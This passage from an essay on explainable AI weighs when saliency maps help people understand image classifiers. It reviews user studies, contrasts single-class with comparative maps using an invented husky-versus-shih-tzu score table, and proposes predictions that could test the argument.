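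In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Furby and colleagues compared players who saw only the recommended move with players who also saw concepts, such as the total value of their cards. With an accurate model, 84.6% of moves were right without concepts and 91.0% with them. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The combined benefit was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), but a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. This is evidence that concepts can help, but because neither group had saliency maps, it doesn't show that concepts make up for what a map lacks.

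To separate the effects of locations and concepts, an experiment needs four groups: one shown only locations, one shown only concepts, one shown both, and one shown neither. If the argument is right, concepts should help most in tasks like the fox task, where people can see the marked region but not what matters about it.

### Different questions need different maps

Whether a location is enough also depends on the question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort these questions in two ways. A question can concern one answer ("Why husky?") or compare two ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). It can also concern a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs. The texture of a dog's fur may help explain why it is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but not why it is a dog and not a cat.

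With some methods, one can answer a comparative question by subtracting one class's scores from the other's. Here are invented scores for a photograph of a husky:

| | Evidence for husky | Evidence for shih-tzu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ears | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Background | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A map for "Why husky?" marks the nose most strongly, although the nose is equally good evidence for a shih-tzu. A map for "Why husky rather than shih-tzu?" marks only the ears. Both maps are correct and come from the same method and network, but only the second would help someone who wants to know how the network distinguishes the two breeds.

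The same could be true of the foxes. If ordinary maps for both species mark the face, a map of the difference might narrow the search to the ears. It still wouldn't show what about the ears matters.

Elisha and colleagues propose new automatic scores for such maps. For a comparative map, they black out the marked pixels in steps of 10% and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities. If the map marks the right evidence, the probability of the model's preferred class should fall relative to the other's. They apply their scores to ten methods, four model architectures and three image collections, but do not test whether matching the map to the question improves human performance.

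### Is the explanation too flexible?

The most serious objection is that people can decide whether a map suits a task after they know the result. Maps helped chess players, and one can say this was because the players needed to know which pieces mattered. If the maps had failed, one could have said that the players already saw every piece and needed to know what to do with them.

In a 2020 study by Shen and Huang, people had to guess which wrong label a classifier had given an image. According to Müller, saliency maps made them worse at this when the mistake came from a link between the label and the background. A background cue has a clear location, as in the husky task, so the argument seems to predict that maps would help. A defender could reply that seeing the background does not reveal which of many labels the classifier chose. That may be true, but if the argument can explain either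 result, it doesn't predict which one will occur.

Müller's coding does not remove this problem, because Müller, the review's only author, inferred what each task demanded. One category, "interpreting the relevance of features", included every image classification task that did not fit a more specific category.

Saliency maps also produced disappointing results on some tasks that seem well suited to them. Müller found seven studies in which people had to understand which image features affected an AI's performance, which is close to what a saliency map shows. Maps helped throughout in two studies and made no difference in one. In the other four, the effect depended on something else, such as whether the AI was right. Supporters can answer that showing a useful location is necessary but not sufficient for a map to help, since people must also notice the map, understand it and act on it. But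 this makes the argument less useful in practice, because a developer who picks a suitable task still cannot count on a benefit.

The most obvious test would be to have people search for a hidden target, but Müller had to leave such studies out of the review. The evidence that highlights help people find targets comes mostly from research on other warning systems and from simulated AI, such as the inspection experiment in which misplaced boxes increased errors. This evidence supports the claim that location matters in a search, but it doesn't show that real attribution methods mark targets well enough to help.

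### Predictions that could fail

To avoid explaining every result after the fact, researchers can change one part of a task and say in advance what should happen:

| Change | Prediction | Result that would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tell half the participants in words where to look | The map stops helping them | The map helps them as much as the others |
| Tell people what the model responds to in the marked region of a fox | Their predictions improve | Their predictions stay the same |
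| Edit the marked features so that two classes look more alike, without moving them | The map helps less | The map helps just as much |
| Move the highlight away from the evidence | Performance falls only where people need the location | It falls just as much where they do not |

The fox test requires a model whose behaviour the researchers know. They could train one on edited images in which only the shape of the ears determines the label. They could then compare people who see only the maps with people who also read "pointed ears" or "round ears". If the words did not help, the failure in the original fox task would need a different explanation.

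A cheaper test could use the existing studies. Müller has published a table describing all 68 on 70 variables. Two or more people who did not know the results could read only each experiment's methods and rate how far knowing where to look would settle the answer. If their ratings agreed with one another but did not predict which studies found a benefit, the match between map and task would explain much less than argued here.
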